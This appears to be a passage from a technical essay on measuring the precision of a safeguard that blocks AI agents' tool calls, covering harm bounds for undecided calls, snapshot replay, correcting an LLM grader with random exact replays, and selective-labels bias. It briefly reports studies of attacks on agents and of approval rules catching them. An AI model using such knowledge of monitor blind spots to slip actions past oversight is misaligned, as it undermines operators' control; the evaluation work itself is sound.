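A range of 36 points is still narrow enough to rule out the claims that nine in ten of this safeguard's blocks are false alarms and that a large majority of them prevent harm.

The range covers every possible answer for the 360 undecided calls, without treating any answer as more likely than another. Unlike a confidence interval, it wouldn't narrow if the analyst collected another 10,000 calls of the same kind. If the 1,000 calls are a random sample from a larger log, the range should also include sampling error, which would widen it to roughly 16% to 57%.

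Leaving out the undecided calls gives 180 harmful calls out of 640, or 28%. This is a fair estimate for the whole log only if the undecided calls are harmful about as often as the others, and there's no particular reason to expect that.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) uses two rules for missing information. To check certain calls against a policy, it rolls the agent back and asks it to repeat the call with an extra piece of information, such as a user's ID. If the call can't be reproduced after five retries, the outcome is labelled "unknown". If the agent can't supply the extra information, the call is labelled "unsafe". The second rule makes sense for a safeguard that has to decide with too little context, but in a count of harm it would move calls from the bottom of the table to the top and raise the 18% without any evidence that those calls would have hurt anyone.

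The range also depends on several assumptions about the calls the analyst did decide:

- *The computed effects are right.* If the snapshot was stale or the tool behaved differently on the copy, calls may be in the wrong group.
- *The harmful diffs were unwanted.* If users had really wanted 18 of the 180 deletions, and had the right to order them, the lower limit falls to 16.2%. These 180 calls are also a count of harm before recovery, since someone might have restored the files.
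- *The harmless diffs stay harmless.* If 5% of the 460 would have set off something harmful beyond the analyst's horizon, that is 23 more calls, and the upper limit rises to 56.3%.

The last assumption is probably the weakest, because a diff can look as trivial as the blank policy fields that crashed Google's Service Control.

Based on the table, keeping a snapshot with every block could narrow the range by as much as 30 points. Perfect forecasts of what people and other systems would have done could narrow it by at most 6, because only 60 calls depend on them, so snapshots are probably the better place to spend effort.

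Repeated blocks within a run also complicate tests of a proposed safeguard on old logs, because a real refusal at the first block might have changed everything the agent did next. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs and counted all the calls that each rule would have sent to a person for approval, including those after the first in a run. They did not infer any prevented harm from these counts. For that purpose, it would be safer to count only the first block in each run.

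### Correcting a cheap grader

Restoring a database and asking someone who knows the business to judge the diff might take an hour per call. An operator with thousands of blocked calls may prefer a faster grader, such as a language model that reads each call and estimates the chance that it would have caused harm.

Such graders can be inaccurate. The judge in *Lumen-bench* classed 94.8% of the 16,822 responses as harmful. One of the researchers labelled 83 responses by hand, and the team used the judge's error rates on those 83 to correct the estimate for the whole set. The corrected estimate was 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 93%.

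*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* has a neat way to correct a cheap prediction with a few expensive checks. The paper uses it to train agents that answer questions, by estimating how much each search or reading decision contributed to a correct answer. Using it to count harm from blocked calls is an extension, which the paper's experiments don't test. For each call, the formula is

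estimate = d + (S/q)(D − d)

In the extended version, the symbols have these meanings:

- d is the cheap grader's estimate of the chance of harm.
- q is the probability that the analyst selects this call for an exact replay.
- S is 1 if the analyst selects it and 0 otherwise.
- D is the result of the exact replay, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

Suppose the grader gives a call a 60% chance of harm, so d = 0.6. The analyst replays one call in five at random, so q = 0.2. The call is in fact harmless, so D = 0. If the analyst doesn't select the call, S = 0 and the estimate stays at 0.6. If the analyst does select it, the estimate is

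0.6 + (1/0.2)(0 − 0.6) = 0.6 − 3 = −2.4

A harm of −2.4 makes no sense for a single call, and 0.6 is wrong too, but the estimate is correct on average. It is 0.6 in 80% of cases and −2.4 in the other 20%, so the average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−2.4) = 0, which is the true harm. Only one in five such calls is replayed, so each replayed call has to represent five, and its correction is multiplied by five. The analyst should add up the estimates over many calls and ignore the individual values.

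The correction works on average even if the grader is terrible, but a bad grader makes the total noisier. The paper gives the variance of each estimate as

σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²

where Δ is the average result of replaying the call and σ² is how much the result varies between replays. If the replay always gives the same result, σ² is zero and only the grader's error matters. In the example the variance is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, so the standard deviation is 1.2. With 640 calls like this one, the estimated harmful share would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the grader had been off by 0.1 instead of 0.6, the margin would be about 1.5 points. Either way, the analyst would have to replay only about 128 of the 640 calls.

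This works only if the analyst selects calls for replay at random, using the recorded value of q, and doesn't add any because they look interesting. The grader's estimates must be fixed before the results come in. If a selected replay crashes, the analyst can't drop it without reporting it, since the calls that crash may be the unusual ones.

The value of q can differ between calls. The paper's rule for allocating limited resources gives more replays to decisions where the prediction is likely to be badly wrong and the replay uses few resources. It also favours decisions that matter more for training, which a harm count can ignore. Between its minimum and maximum, q is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error divided by the resources the replay uses. All else equal, a call that takes four times the resources to replay would therefore have half the chance of selection.

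But q must be above zero for every call. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that learns only from the actions it lets through, so it can never correct a wrongly low score. Making the gate slightly random doesn't help if actions scoring below a threshold still have no chance of running. The paper's remedy is to give every action a minimum chance above zero.

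Giving even the worst-looking call a 20% chance of running would be reckless on a live system, but with replay the analyst can do it on a confined copy. This is probably the strongest practical reason to prefer replay to experiments with the safeguard itself.

Some evidence suggests that the correction improves estimates in its original use. In a small artificial environment where the researchers could work out every possible future, it reduced the predictor's typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. But the method depends on accurate checks. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, the trained agent's score on one question-answering test fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about level with a method that used replays without this correction.

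The same would be true of a harm count. If the person judging the diffs always treats deleting inactive customers as harmful, even at a shop whose privacy policy requires it, then D is wrong every time and averaging won't correct it. Zhao and colleagues similarly limit their claim for their sandbox runs, calling the feedback "correct" only for the action they tested, in the state they restored, under the safety checks they had.

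The correction also does nothing for the 300 calls in the example that nobody can replay, because their q is zero.

### Checking previews on calls that ran

An operator can test the previews on calls that the safeguard allows. The operator computes each call's effect just before it runs, then compares the predicted diff with the real one. The Terraform studies lacked this comparison, which an operator can collect during ordinary work.

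It's worth recording both how often the preview produced an answer and how often that answer was right. A tool that previews only simple file edits could have a perfect match rate and still be no use for most blocked calls.

The operator can also use allowed calls to test the assumption that a call whose diff looks harmless won't cause trouble later. The operator can pick 2,000 allowed calls with harmless-looking diffs and check a week later whether any caused trouble. If 10 did, the rate is 0.5%. At that rate, about two of the 460 calls in the example would cause trouble.

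Unfortunately, the selective labels problem comes back here, because the safeguard chose which calls would run. Suppose previews match the real result for 99% of file edits but only 80% of shell scripts:

| | File edits | Shell scripts | Overall match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed calls | 90% | 10% | 97.1% |
| Blocked calls | 20% | 80% | 83.8% |

An operator who tested the previews on allowed calls and reported 97% accuracy would badly overstate how accurate the previews are on blocked calls. Calculating the rate separately for each type of call and reweighting the results, as in the second row, fixes this particular error.

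Reweighting still assumes that a blocked script is as easy to preview as an allowed one. That may be false, because the safeguard may have allowed familiar scripts from the team's repository and blocked ones an agent had just written. If the safeguard always blocks some type of call, such as sending secrets to an outside address, there are no allowed calls of that type to test.

The operator can better estimate what blocked calls would have done by looking at calls that the safeguard only just allowed, which should resemble the ones it only just blocked. A user may also overrule the safeguard and let a blocked call run later, which gives the operator a real result. But users presumably do this when they think a call is safe, so these calls are likely to be less harmful than other blocked calls.

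### The calls nobody can compute

The methods themselves introduce a second kind of selection, because the calls whose outcomes an analyst can compute may differ from the ones they can't. In the runs that Waghmare and Sufi studied, 47 attacks succeeded, but the researchers could link only 29 to a particular action. One of their approval rules would have sent the action to a person for approval in all 29 cases. The rule therefore covered 100% of the attacks they could trace, but if it had missed the other 18, its coverage would be 29 out of 47, or 62%. Waghmare and Sufi state that the result isn't a general prevention rate.

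Sankar and colleagues' safeguard couldn't determine the effect of 15% of the calls it stopped during harmless DTap tasks and 13% of those it stopped during attacks. These results don't clearly support the idea that the calls whose effects can't be computed are the most dangerous. On this benchmark, an unknown effect was not a sign of an attack, though real logs could easily be different.

Whether a call counts as computable also depends on the method. Across all the DTap tests, the safeguard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects. Almost half were general shell commands, many of which an analyst could run on a copy. Another 835 were market orders for shares, with no stated price. Running them on a copy wouldn't recover the outcome, because the price would have come from the market at the moment of the trade.

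The analyst should therefore record why each call wasn't computable. In the example of 1,000 blocked calls, if the backup system failed at random, a missing snapshot probably has little to do with how harmful the call was. But if a call can't be computed because it would have contacted an unknown server, that reason may be related to how harmful the call was.

An analyst can also narrow the range by picking a few of the 300 uncomputed calls at random and working much harder on them. With a day for each call, the analyst might rebuild the missing state from other logs, or ask the owner of an outside system what it would have done. Suppose the analyst picks 30, settles all of them and finds that 12 are harmful. The harmful share of the 300 is then probably between 25% and 58%, or about 74 to 173 calls. With the 60 calls that depend on people or other systems still undecided, the safeguard's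 precision is between about 25% and 41%, compared with 18% to 54% before the sampling. If the analyst can't settle some of the 30, those calls should count as harmless in the lower limit and harmful in the upper one.
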